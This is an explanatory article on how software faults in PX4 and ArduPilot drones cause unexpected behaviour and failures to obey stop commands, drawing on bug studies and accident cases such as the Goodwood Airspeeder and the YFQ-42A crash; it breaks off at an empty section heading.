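# Software faults in autonomous drones: predictability, reliability and the failure to obey shutdown commands

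## How a drone is controlled and what it means to stop one

An autonomous drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board and no pilot continuously working its controls. People choose where it goes and can order it to stop, but software called the autopilot flies it, estimating its position and motion and commanding its motors and control surfaces. People send orders and read the drone's reports from a ground station, which may be just a laptop and a radio. The two main open-source autopilots are PX4 and ArduPilot. Anyone can read their code to trace what happens to an order after it reaches the aircraft.

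A fault in this software can make a drone do something nobody ordered or keep it from acting on an order to stop. Such failures can also have other causes. In 2019 a 95 kg demonstrator climbed to about 8,000 feet over southern England after its kill switch had no effect. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the accident report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), criticises the aircraft's design and build quality. Whether a stop order works depends on what lies between the order and the motors, and on the kind of stop ordered.

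### From the ground station to the motors

A simple drone needs little hardware. PX4's developers describe a flight controller and the electronic speed controllers that drive the motors. The flight controller is a small computer that runs the autopilot and often contains inertial sensors, a compass and a barometer. Most drones also carry a satellite receiver to determine their position.

Suppose a PX4 drone is surveying a building site when the operator sees a crane in its path and presses "pause". The ground station encodes the order as a message in MAVLink, the protocol that both PX4 and ArduPilot use to receive commands. Each message includes a checksum that lets the receiver detect corrupted data. A command consists of an identifying number and up to seven parameters, such as a latitude, a longitude and an altitude. MAVLink's *Command Protocol* requires the drone to acknowledge every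 command. If no acknowledgement arrives, the ground station resends the command, giving up after a set number of attempts. An answer of "accepted" means that the command arrived, that it is valid and that the autopilot will attempt it, but it does not confirm that the drone is slowing down.

Once on board, the order still has to pass through several stages. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the command that ground stations use to pause or reposition a PX4 drone. A handler decodes the message and publishes it on an internal message bus, where modules can read the kinds of message they subscribe to. According to PX4's *Modules Reference*, the commander module contains the logic for switching modes and starting failsafes. The navigator runs missions, takeoff and return, and checks the geofence, a boundary stored in software that the drone must not cross. To pause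 or reposition the drone, the navigator produces a setpoint, the position where the drone should be.

According to PX4's developers, the position controller then compares the setpoint with the drone's estimated position and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap. Further controllers calculate how fast the drone must rotate to reach that tilt. A mixer converts the result into a command for each motor, based on where the motors sit on the airframe. This whole chain keeps running during a pause. A multicopter, a drone held up by several upward-thrusting propellers, pauses because its controllers have received a new target position and keep adjusting the motors to hold the drone there.

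Sensor data travel in the opposite direction. Most drivers sample the inertial sensors 1,000 times a second and publish the result 250 times a second. An estimator combines these readings with other measurements into one estimate of attitude and position, which the controllers depend on. The drone reports its state to the ground station over MAVLink. The navigator runs much more slowly than the sensor drivers. Modules that run at different rates and exchange messages can briefly hold different versions of what the drone is supposed to be doing. ArduPilot passes commands along mainly by direct function calls, but Liang and colleagues point out that a single command still spreads through several modules before it affects a motor.

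### Modes, missions and failsafes

How the autopilot responds to an order depends on its mode, a state such as takeoff, hold, mission or return. Copter, the ArduPilot version for multicopters and helicopters, has 25 modes, and ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists ten of them as regularly used. The autopilot will enter some modes only when it has valid position information. In mission mode, the drone follows a list of waypoints and actions, such as takeoff and landing, that the operator uploaded beforehand, and nobody has to touch the controls.

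A person or a failsafe can change a drone's mode. A failsafe is a response that the autopilot starts by itself after it detects a fault, a low battery or a lost link. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes first hold the drone in position for a configurable number of seconds, so that people can notice the problem and override the response by selecting another mode. Moving the control sticks during this wait does not override the response, which a pilot under stress could easily forget. When the wait ends, the autopilot carries out the configured action. If two failsafes trigger together, it carries out the more severe action, so a drone with "return" set for one and "land" for the other will land.

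When a drone loses its radio connection to the ground station, known as lost link, it cannot receive any commands, including one to stop, and can only do what somebody configured before the flight. PX4 treats the loss of the pilot's hand controller and the loss of the ground station's data connection as separate events, each with its own timeout and action. Until the hand controller's timeout expires, the drone keeps flying by the last stick position it received, so the developers advise a short timeout. The drone then holds and waits for the controller to reconnect. This delay can be longer on long-range flights, where brief dropouts are common and returning after each one would ruin the flight. Users can also disable the lost-link response in particular modes, so a drone that flies on after losing its link may be doing what its owner configured.

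### Fault, failure, reliability and predictability

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. The standard definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, including its stored information and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until circumstances activate it, and many errors never cause a failure.

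A flaw that Liang and colleagues found in PX4, and reproduced in a simulator, shows the fault, error and failure in order. The fault is that the commander and the navigator don't coordinate their use of a piece of shared data. It stays dormant on most pauses, but occasionally the timing lets the commander record the pause while the navigator keeps the old waypoint as its target. That stale target is the error. The failure is that the drone visibly flies on towards the next waypoint after its operator told it to stop.

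Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the code matches its specification but the specification described the system's function inadequately. For example, if the specification sets no minimum height for the return flight and the drone hits a hillside on its way home, the drone has failed, even though a programmer would find no mistake in the code.

They define reliability as continuity of correct service. For a drone, this means how often it does what people require of it, and how long it goes without a lapse. Predictability is whether the people around the drone can tell what it will do next, even when something has gone wrong. A drone can be predictable without being reliable. One with a poor radio might lose its link on every tenth flight, yet each time hold for ten seconds, climb to the same height and come home. It is an unreliable survey aircraft, but its crew know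 where to look for it. The PX4 pause flaw is the opposite case. The pause may work on nearly every attempt, but when it fails, the ground station still shows the drone in hold mode. The operator has no reason to try another command until the drone has visibly failed to stop, and by then it is closer to the crane.

Neither property guarantees safety, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A drone that cuts its motors whenever it loses its link is predictable, but it could injure people below when it falls.

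### The stop commands, from mild to severe

Stopping a drone can mean at least six things. PX4's developers rank failsafe responses by increasing severity, from hold through return, land and disarm to flight termination. Pausing is less severe than any of these because the operator can resume the mission afterwards.

| Command | What the drone does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Interrupts the mission and stays near its present position | Command link, navigator, position estimate, thrust |
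| Hold | Hovers or circles until another order or a failsafe | Position estimate, thrust |
| Return | Flies to a stored home position or other return point, usually to land | Global position estimate, stored home position, thrust, enough battery for the trip |
| Land | Descends where it is, then disarms | Local position estimate, controlled thrust |
| Disarm | Stops the motors | A path from the order to the motors, and an autopilot that permits the order in flight |
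| Terminate | Ends the flight at once by cutting power or releasing a parachute | A path from the order to the power supply or the parachute |

Any of these also needs a working radio link if a person is to order it, while a failsafe starts from on board.

Much of what is possible in the upper half of the table depends on the drone's position estimate. A global estimate places the drone on the Earth, usually with satellite positioning. A local one only tracks its movement relative to a starting point, for which a downward-facing camera can be enough. PX4's *Land Mode (Multicopter)* accepts a local estimate, because the drone only has to avoid drifting sideways on the way down. If the estimate deteriorates during an autonomous flight, PX4 tries to return. It lands instead if it lacks a global or home position, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends and drifts with the wind.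 ArduPilot handles the loss differently. A forum thread, *Does the Land mode require an external u-blox*, cites its documentation as saying that the drone can land without satellite positioning while the pilot controls its sideways lean, which works if a pilot is watching. Choosing "land" on two different ground stations can therefore make the aircraft behave differently and require different things of the person operating it.

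Return also depends on the battery. PX4 can start a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, but it may have no estimate of the remaining time if, for example, nobody has entered the battery's capacity. Without an estimate, this failsafe never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. A simpler failsafe based on battery percentage remains, but it doesn't account for how far away the drone is.

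Disarming a drone prevents its motors from turning. This is routine on the ground, but in flight it makes a multicopter fall. The PX4 autopilot therefore ignores the pilot's disarm switch during flight in position mode and all autonomous modes, and accepts it only in a few manual modes. An engineer using the autopilot's command console must add a "force" option to disarm the drone in the air. Someone who flips the disarm switch in an emergency and sees no effect may think the drone has malfunctioned, when the autopilot is applying a rule meant to prevent an accidental crash.

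A pilot can use the kill switch to crash a drone deliberately. PX4's version stops all motor outputs at once, in any mode, and the motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. Flight termination, as described in PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, turns off all the autopilot's controllers and sets every output to a preset value, which can release a parachute. Neither action depends on position data, so both are useful after almost everything else has failed. However, an unwanted shutdown, in which a stopping function acts when it should not, can destroy a working aircraft. PX4's developers leave termination disabled by default for geofence breaches and for failures detected in flight, and the owner has to change a setting to enable it.

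### Why no state is always safe

Designers of machines on the ground can often rely on a safe state, a condition the machine can enter after any fault. For many factory robots, the safe state is power off, with brakes holding the arm still until a technician arrives. But an aircraft "cannot simply pull over to the side of the road" (Mejias and Roberts, 2026, *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*).

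Every way of stopping a drone is dangerous in some places. Holding uses up the battery and may leave the drone in the path of a helicopter. A return flight crosses whatever lies between the drone and home. Landing puts the drone down on ground the autopilot has no information about, which is why PX4's developers recommend a slow descent. Cutting the power makes the drone fall, and the AAIB warns that even a small drone falling from a few metres could kill a person it struck. In May 2026, almost 90 drones fell out of a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival, in a failure that Mejias and Roberts say people have blamed on radio interference. The drones landed in the harbour and injured nobody, but the same fall over the spectators could have killed people.

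The right way to stop a drone therefore depends on its height, what is below it and which parts still work, and designers have to make much of this decision before takeoff. The development version of PX4, for example, lets an operator set an inner boundary at which the drone holds and an outer one at which it terminates the flight if holding did not keep it inside. The gap between the two must leave the aircraft enough room to stop or turn, which depends on the kind of vehicle.

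A multicopter can stop in mid-air, but it depends entirely on thrust to stay there. It brakes by tilting backward. Its nominal stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its braking deceleration. At 12 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres, plus an allowance for wind and for the time the braking takes to build up.

A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. To hold its position, it flies in a circle, and the gap between the boundaries must be at least the radius of that circle. If it loses its position estimate in an autonomous mode, PX4 first makes it circle at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the estimate recovers, and then makes it descend. A fixed-wing drone copes with a dead motor better than a multicopter does because it can glide, and its designers can choose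 control-surface settings for termination that may make the glide survivable.

An uncrewed boat may run the same code, since PX4 uses one codebase for aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, but it stays afloat without its engine running. Of the three, the boat comes nearest to having a safe state. Without power it coasts and then drifts. Its operators have time to recover it in open water, but may have very little in a harbour or shipping lane.

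## How software faults produce unexpected behaviour

Designers need a list of what might go wrong with a drone before they can choose how it should stop. They can make one by following the chain from the sensors to the motors and asking at each stage what would happen if the output were wrong, late, out of date or missing. Each entry should name the fault, the conditions that activate it and the behaviour people would see. An entry such as "navigation error" is too vague to test for or recognise in flight.

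PX4's developers have since fixed the faults listed below. In *An Exploratory Investigation of Log Anomalies in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues matched each fault to the flight log, the drone's recording of its sensor data and commands.

| Fault | What activates it | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing checks that the cruise speed is below the maximum speed | The owner lowers the maximum speed but not the cruise speed | Oscillates as the controller keeps pulling it back to the lower speed |
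| A formula gives the wrong point for leaving a circle | A fixed-wing drone circles counterclockwise before landing | Approaches on a line shifted to one side |
| Control lapses during a change of mode | A fixed-wing drone leaves altitude control | Cuts its throttle to zero |
| Data from two motion sensors cover different time intervals | The drone navigates with a sensor that watches the ground move past | Drifts slowly |
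| Targets and controller use different coordinate systems | A fixed-wing drone takes its targets from an external source | Flies straight on instead of following the targets |

A crew that tested landings only from clockwise circles would not have found the error in the formula. Few people would think to vary the circling direction unprompted, so it helps to compare a new list of test conditions with the faults that others have found.

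### What the public records show

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) reviewed 8,560 closed reports about PX4 and ArduPilot in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The reports came from GitHub, a website where users report problems and programmers publish fixes. The researchers kept those that developers had labelled as bugs, or software faults, and had fixed by changing the code. This left 569 bugs, 201 in PX4 and 368 in ArduPilot. Two of the researchers spent half a year labelling the causes, comparing results after each round until they agreed.

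They classed 168 of the bugs as specific to drones because their causes are rare in ordinary software or much more common in drones. These bugs fell into eight kinds: limits, mathematics, inconsistency between hardware and software, priority, parameters, hardware support, correction of sensor data, and initialisation. Flawed hardware support, mostly defects in the small programs that communicate with sensors and other devices, made up 17.3%.

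Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 394 bug reports from 2016 to 2019 for *Avis*, a paper about a tool that makes simulated sensors fail. They removed 29 reports about development tools and 150 that were duplicates, false, irrelevant or too vague. They sorted the remaining 215 by cause, by symptom and by whether standard settings were enough to trigger the bug. Semantic bugs, in which the drone behaves illogically without any preceding hardware fault, made up 68%. Sensor bugs, in which the autopilot mishandles a sensor failure, made up only 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that crashed the aircraft. About a third of the sensor bugs had serious symptoms.

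Both surveys cover older code and bugs that developers had already fixed. The two autopilots grew from about 2.1 million lines of code in the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues to 3.3 million in their 2024 study. The later study counted 2,036 bugs among 11,321 closed reports. PX4's total rose by 1,183 bugs although only 1,154 more reports had closed, so at least part of the increase must come from a change in labelling or counting, and the higher count does not show that the software got worse. More recently, Liang and colleagues searched the two autopilots for logic flaws instead of relying on users' reports, and confirmed 105 that were previously unknown.

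Reports for 178 of the 2,036 bugs included a flight log. Missing or wrong bounds on a value caused 34.8% of these cases and five of the 12 crashes among them (41.67%). With so few crashes, the second percentage is less precise than it looks. It is also compatible with the 40% that Taylor and colleagues attribute to sensor bugs. If a sensor delivers a bad value and the code fails to reject it, a researcher could reasonably classify the crash as either a sensor bug or a bounds bug.

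Public reports also miss faults. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* examined sensor bugs in simulation and found that the repositories under-reported the bugs' frequency and impact. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* that automatic scans of ArduPilot's code found 889 defects over four years, of which 431 were unresolved when the regular scans ended in 2019. Most of the defects involved memory use, and some may never have affected a flight. None of these counts gives a failure rate per flight hour, because GitHub has no record of the flights on which nothing went wrong.

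### How the main kinds of fault work

Many numbers in an autopilot are safe only within a certain range. At the time of the 2021 study, PX4 had 1,306 limits, and a limit can be wrong. PX4 represents the position of a control surface as a number from −1 to 1, because the surface can move either way. Its developers once allowed the same range for throttle, where the lowest valid value is zero, and negative thrust would crash a fixed-wing drone. In another case, they forgot to check a target speed after calculating it, and a drone flew away. They fixed this by limiting the speed in every direction.

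Missing limits are especially dangerous when errors accumulate. In one crash that Wang and colleagues examined in 2024, changes in temperature slightly distorted a drone's measurement of vertical acceleration. The flight was normal at first, but nothing checked the size of the error, which grew until the estimator could no longer handle it. Such errors can grow quickly because an autopilot calculates speed by adding up acceleration over time, and distance by adding up speed. If no other sensor corrected it, a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared would become a speed error of 3 metres per second and a position error of 90 metres after one minute.

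Faulty formulas can be just as hard to spot. One PX4 fault affected tailsitters, aircraft that take off standing on their tails and then tip forward to fly like aeroplanes. The code calculated the tilt using the inverse cosine, which is defined only for numbers from −1 to 1. Rounding could push the input to 1.00001, and the computer would then return "not a number" instead of an angle. This left the autopilot without a target tilt, so the switch to forward flight failed. Mistakes with units are similarly hard to spot, because a stored value of 50 may not show whether it is in metres or feet. Taylor and colleagues found unit conversion mistakes that sent drones to the wrong location.

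Code that works for one aircraft can also fail on another. PX4's land detector is the module that works out whether the drone is on the ground. A startup script launched the multicopter version of this module on an aircraft that needed a different version, so the aircraft could not take off.

An autopilot's response to a failed sensor has to suit what the drone is doing at the time. Autopilots can switch to a spare sensor, discard invalid readings or estimate the drone's state from other sensors. Taylor and colleagues describe an ArduPilot drone whose inertial sensors fail at the very end of a landing. The autopilot detects the failure and starts a return flight guided by satellite positioning. This is safe at normal height, but satellite positioning is too imprecise to guide a large change of altitude close to the ground, and the drone crashes. If the autopilot had checked the drone's height,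 it could have finished the landing. In many of the cases they studied, developers had chosen a default response, such as a return flight, assuming that the drone could always carry it out.

Priority faults arise when software does things in the wrong order. A PX4 barometer driver converted the pressure reading before the temperature reading, even though the pressure conversion relied on a result from the temperature conversion. The two lines of code shared no variables, so their order seemed not to matter. A developer found the fault while working from the sensor's data sheet, which described the dependence.

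Timing can matter as much as order. In another PX4 case, the land detector received data only once a second, and the timeout that depended on it was too short. The drone shut down in the air before it could complete a failsafe landing.

Initialisation faults occur when a program uses a value before setting it, or fails to reset it after earlier use. ArduPilot's developers once had to add a missing line of code to initialise the battery monitor at startup. In many programming languages, an unset variable contains whatever was left in that part of memory. The leftover value can change between starts, so a program may fail after some starts but not others, even if the code has not changed.

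### Settings that fail in combination

A drone can also misbehave because of its settings. The PX4 autopilot has more than 1,000 parameters, which developers and owners use to adapt it to an aircraft and its task. Some parameter faults are coding errors. For instance, an extra underscore in a name made PX4 look up the wrong parameter for the final stage of a fixed-wing landing. Configuration faults can occur even when the code is correct, if the owner chooses values that do not work together.

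Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RisConFix* that some combinations of settings make flight unstable even though every value in them is a recommended one. Limits on lean angle and thrust, for example, can interact. When a multicopter leans, part of its thrust pushes it sideways, so to keep its height it needs its hover thrust divided by the cosine of the lean angle. Konapalli and colleagues found a correction of this form in ArduPilot. The drone needs about 15% more thrust at 30 degrees than in a hover, and twice as much at 60 degrees. Suppose an owner allows a lean of 60 degrees for windy days but limits thrust to one and a half times the hover value to spare the battery. Either setting could be harmless by itself, but together they make the drone sink whenever it leans more than about 48 degrees.

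Han and colleagues tested 1,421 problematic ArduPilot configurations in simulation. Their monitor detected drones straying from the route, losing thrust, getting stuck or crashing in 1,380 of the flights. The configurations came from a collection of known bad ones, so the result does not show how often owners choose bad settings.

The researchers then had language models propose new settings during the flight. DeepSeek restored normal flight in all 1,380 cases and Qwen in 1,171. These results suggest that changing the settings often fixes the problem, but using this method on a real aircraft would mean trying untested settings in the air.

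### A waypoint that the drone can never reach

Modules that work correctly on their own can fail together if one uses an outdated copy of shared information. PX4's pause command can fail this way, and Liang and colleagues found a similar flaw in how PX4 handles the home altitude. With that flaw, a sensible action by the operator can lead to a failure several steps later.

PX4 can store a waypoint's height relative to home. Suppose a survey crew starts in a valley 100 metres above sea level and sets a waypoint 60 metres above home. The navigator adds the two numbers and publishes a target altitude of 160 metres. While the drone is on its way, the crew drives up a hill to 130 metres and sets home to its new position so that the drone will return there.

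The new home altitude reaches the navigator, which needs it for two calculations:

1. The navigator repeatedly tests whether the drone has reached the waypoint. It adds the waypoint's 60 metres to the current home altitude, so this test now requires the drone to be near 190 metres.
2. The navigator calculates the target for the position controller only when the drone reaches a waypoint or someone changes the mission. Neither has happened, so the target is still 160 metres.
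3. The drone arrives at 160 metres. The test finds a gap of 30 metres, which is more than the permitted tolerance, and does not count the waypoint as reached.
4. Because the drone has not "reached" the waypoint, the navigator doesn't calculate a new target. The drone can't climb to 190 metres until it gets a new target, and it can't get one by flying the mission until it has climbed.

A drone keeps turning back towards a point it has already passed and circles there indefinitely because its software does not recalculate the target when the home altitude changes. Both calculations use the same correct formula, so a programmer who checked either one alone would find nothing wrong.

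Judging by the code, any change to the mission should also resolve the problem, because it makes the navigator recalculate the target. A crew that did not know about the flaw would have little reason to try this. If the crew had moved to a spot only slightly higher, the gap would have stayed within the tolerance and the mission would have continued normally.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

Anyone can check this explanation against PX4's public code, but when a military drone crashes, outsiders usually depend on what its maker and operator release. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet, for the US Air Force, which wants such aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries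 and gave no cause.

General Atomics announced on 21 May that YFQ-42A test flights had resumed. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company attributed the loss to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and announced a software fix. Its president, David Alexander, said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026).

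A mistake about weight or balance can be serious for any aircraft. Weight determines how much lift the wings must produce. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds when the tail surfaces move, and how readily the aircraft returns to steady flight after a disturbance. If the real centre of gravity is further back than the value in the software, a command of the usual size can pitch the nose too far. Just after takeoff, the aircraft has little height in which to recover. General Atomics has not explained whether this happened.

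The published explanation is the company's, although the Air Force took part in the review and Defense One (2026) describes a joint investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases. He said that the programme had "identified a risk, learned from the data" and cleared the aircraft to fly, but he did not describe the fault. The Air Force does not appear to have published its own accident report. One may still follow, as these reports can take a long time. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026), the report on a drone lost on 31 August 2025 came out on 13 August 2026.

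The company says the investigators therefore blamed software. The autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" that two other companies are developing to choose the aircraft's manoeuvres, and nothing released so far implicates the AI pilot. It isn't publicly known whether the autopilot contained a wrong formula, received a wrong figure or used an outdated one. Designers elsewhere therefore know to consider errors in weight or balance, but they can't check their own code for the same mistake.

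General Atomics says that technical authorities approved the fix after a stringent evaluation, but it does not describe the tests. In *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, Stassis (2026) reported in December that the aircraft type has since fired a missile at a digital target.

### Why a fault can seem to come and go

Most autopilot code is deterministic, meaning that it produces the same output whenever it starts from the same internal state and receives the same inputs at the same moments. A drone may still fly a mission perfectly nine times and go wrong on the tenth, because the sensor readings, the temperature and the contents of the autopilot's memory differed slightly without the operator knowing. Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that developers had trouble reproducing faults because nobody can recreate the physical conditions of a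 flight exactly.

Small differences in timing can also change how a drone behaves. Konapalli and colleagues describe how ArduPilot runs its control tasks in a fixed order, with the position controller running 50 times a second. A new target can therefore take effect at once or wait up to 20 milliseconds, depending on when it arrives. This delay is usually harmless, but with a flaw like the one in PX4's pause command, a few milliseconds can determine whether a module acts on an old value. An operator cannot see that timing or repeat it by pressing a button.

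The landing crash in ArduPilot shows how ordinary conditions can combine into a rare one. Suppose a drone's inertial sensors fail on one flight in 1,000, with the failure equally likely at any moment of a 20-minute flight. If the drone spends the last six seconds below two metres, the sensors will fail during those seconds on one flight in 200,000. Taylor and colleagues knew that the sensors had to fail below two metres, so they could trigger the crash repeatedly in simulation, though a pilot who saw it happen would probably call it a freak accident.

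Some faults are much easier to trigger than others. Taylor and colleagues could reproduce 47% of the sensor bugs with standard settings. The others needed special conditions, such as wind, humidity or a particular type of aircraft. A successful repeat flight after an unexplained incident is therefore weak evidence that the drone is sound, because the crew may have flown without the condition that triggers the fault.

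### Faults that leave the program running

When a program crashes, it stops running, and a monitor such as ArduPilot's watchdog can detect that it has stopped responding. In the home-altitude example, by contrast, every module keeps running and exchanging valid messages. The autopilot reports no error because the drone is flying accurately to the target it has.

Many semantic bugs produce no obvious symptoms in flight. Taylor and colleagues classed 90% of those in their survey as asymptomatic. Common signs were wrong log messages, commands that did nothing and gradual drift, which a crew could easily attribute to wind.

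Even when people watch a drone closely, they may not know whether its behaviour is correct. Testers need a rule for deciding this, known as a test oracle. Such a rule is hard to write for a drone because more than one path between two points may complete the task. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even a path identical to that of an earlier successful flight may be wrong if the wind has changed. They found that developers relied heavily on experts to judge such cases, and that these judgements may be unreliable.

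The flight path also gives few clues to where the fault is. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which a drone departed from its planned flight. The causes fell into eight patterns and were spread over 12 modules. PX4's developers took 49.5 days on average to fix faults of this type, compared with about 34 days for other bugs.

Flight logs help developers find faulty code. In their 2021 study, Wang and colleagues could tell how developers had located 35 of the PX4 faults. The developers found 21 of these from flight logs and only three by reproducing the problem. Yet fewer than one in ten of the bugs in the 2024 count came with a log.

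## Why a drone may not obey a stop command

A drone that flies on after an order to stop looks much the same to its crew whatever the cause. An investigator can narrow the cause down by following the order from the person who gave it to the motors, with one question for each step:

1. Did anyone send the order?
2. Did the drone receive it?
3. Did the autopilot accept it?
4. Did the autopilot act on it?
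5. Did that action stop the drone?

The first "no" shows where the order failed. People who skip these questions tend to say that the drone "ignored" the order, which could mean that a wire broke, that the autopilot correctly rejected a dangerous order, or that the code contains a fault. Correcting the code would fix only the last of these.

### The kill switch at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019, a pilot was flying an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II by hand for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. The aircraft was a three-metre multicopter with four propellers, built as a smaller version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. About 65 seconds after takeoff, it levelled off during a turn without a command from the pilot. He told the colleague beside him, who was in charge of the kill switch. The colleague tried the switch, but it did not work, and the aircraft climbed to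 about 8,000 feet.

The Airspeeder's flight controller was designed to hold the throttle at its last setting if it lost the pilot's radio signal, and to level the aircraft using its motion sensors. The signal was lost just after the aircraft started a climbing turn, so the controller held a throttle setting that kept it climbing. The aircraft rose for more than four minutes, at first at about 2,000 feet a minute, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then the battery ran down, and the aircraft fell into a wheat field 40 metres from the nearest houses.

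The company had chosen this response to give the pilot time to regain the link. Its safety documents stated that without pilot input the aircraft would gradually lose height and crash-land. The AAIB points out that this would happen only once the battery was empty, after up to eight minutes of flight. Other drones can fly for much longer. In May 2020, a 25 kg fixed-wing drone with enough fuel for 90 hours flew away during a test in Latvia, and the authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search. It was found in a tree 13 days after takeoff.

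The Airspeeder's kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency. To use it, the colleague had to type a command on a laptop connected by a USB cable to a bare circuit board with an antenna. On the aircraft, a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, controlled the power supply to the flight controller. The relay was "normally closed", so it let current through unless the kill switch opened it. The motors would therefore keep running if the transmitter, the radio signal, the kill switch's onboard battery or the wiring failed. The company had wanted to keep control of the aircraft if the kill switch broke, but the AAIB considered it safer, over a cleared area, for a failed kill switch to cut the power.

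Nobody could tell whether the kill switch was still working, because its radio link was one-way. The crew had tested it successfully just before takeoff, but that could not show whether it would still work a minute later at the far end of the display area. The company told the AAIB that the crew had also tested the radio range the day before. They took the control box out of the aircraft and carried it around the edge of the flying area while the pilot watched the signal strength, which never fell below four bars out of five. However, they tested only the pilot's link, not the kill switch's, and never repeated the test with the box inside the aircraft, where the aluminium frame might have blocked some of the signal.

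### What the investigators could and could not establish

The AAIB concluded that a lost radio link caused the loss of control. It could not establish why the link failed, but thought the likely cause was either radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system. It did not blame a fault in the code, although it noted that the company had not developed its software to any level of assurance. The flight controller must have kept running, because the motors would have stopped without it. It levelled the drone and froze the throttle because it was designed to do so when it lost the signal.

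The crew had set the pilot's transmitter to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power they had used in Australia. In open air, radio range grows with the square root of the power, so this change alone would cut the range to about a tenth. The AAIB still expected the range to be sufficient, since the display stayed within 150 metres of the pilot. But a weaker signal leaves less margin against interference, and mobile phone networks and other devices were allowed to use the same frequency.

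The reason the kill switch failed is harder to establish. After the crash, its relay and one of its battery leads were detached from the circuit board, and the loss of either would have disabled the switch. When investigators reattached them, the switch worked in every test, so a permanent defect elsewhere on the board is unlikely. The tests do not show whether the parts came off in flight, which would explain the failure, or when the aircraft hit the ground. If they were still attached in flight, the signal may not have reached the aircraft, or a loose wire may have briefly interrupted the circuit. The aircraft had no flight recorder that could have shown which explanation was correct.

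A single cause may also have disabled both links, even though they were meant to back each other up. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The two systems used different frequencies and batteries, but they shared a box. The crew had taken that box from another Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before, and had not inspected it in detail. The AAIB thought that reusing the box may have contributed to the accident, but could not show that it did.

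There were conflicting accounts of whether the crew had tried to use the kill switch. In August the company told Britain's aviation regulator that they had not, because the aircraft was over the crowd and cutting its power would have been dangerous. The chief pilot later confirmed to the AAIB that this account was wrong, and the company could not establish where it had come from. The AAIB accepted that the crew had tried the switch. A saved record of the commands typed on the laptop would have quickly shown which account was correct.

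Where a link carries replies, as MAVLink does, an investigator can look for the drone's acknowledgement. A missing acknowledgement does not prove that the command never arrived, because the drone may have received it and the reply may have been lost. The investigator can tell these cases apart only with a log from the drone.

### Orders that the autopilot refuses

A drone can receive a command intact and still not act on it because the autopilot rejects it. Disarming in flight is the clearest example. PX4 rejects the pilot's disarm switch in most flight modes, and both main autopilots require extra confirmation when the command comes from a ground station.

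A ground station arms and disarms a drone with the same MAVLink command. According to ArduPilot's *Arming and Disarming*, the command's first parameter is 1 to arm and 0 to disarm. The second is normally 0, which lets the autopilot's safety checks block the command. Setting it to 21196 skips the checks. Under the MAVLink definitions in PX4BuildBot's *Commit 31cc5bb3*, an ordinary disarm works when the drone has landed, and 21196 forces a disarm even in flight.

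This protects against accidental commands, but it also means that two orders called "disarm" can have opposite results in the air. PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration* describes sending these orders from a ground station by MAVLink or with switches and stick movements on a hand controller. A crew may not know which of these methods includes the special number. Experienced users also disagree about when the number is needed. In a thread on ArduPilot's forum, *Disarm in flight and emergency stop feature*, one user recalled accidentally disarming a drone in flight, and another thought that this required the number. These posts do not establish what a particular version of the software will do.

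Testing the disarm button before takeoff also won't show whether it works in flight. On the ground the autopilot accepts an ordinary disarm, so the test succeeds and the crew may believe they have an emergency stop. They need to try the same button on a simulated drone in flight, using the real drone's software version and settings.

An autopilot can also lose part of a command that the operator gave correctly. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 lets an operator include a forced disarm as a step in a mission, but drops the special number that marks the disarm as forced before carrying out that step. The commander module then treats the step as an ordinary disarm, which it would reject in flight. PX4 accepts the mission at upload without warning the operator. Of the 105 flaws that Liang and colleagues confirmed, 57 concerned how the autopilots check and handle the inputs to a command. Some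 handlers accepted a parameter as valid and then discarded it without giving the ground station a clear sign of the error.

Return orders depend on the drone's position estimate, so a fault in that estimate can also make them fail. The AAIB describes a DJI Matrice M600 that suffered a "GPS compass" error and switched to manual flight. Its pilot ordered it to return, but by the time he realised that it was not responding, it was out of sight. It drifted in the wind until it hit the roof of a house. The pilot might have saved it by taking manual control sooner, and the AAIB recommended that commercial operators regularly practise for emergencies and keep up their manual flying skills.

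### The hovering drone at Young Harris

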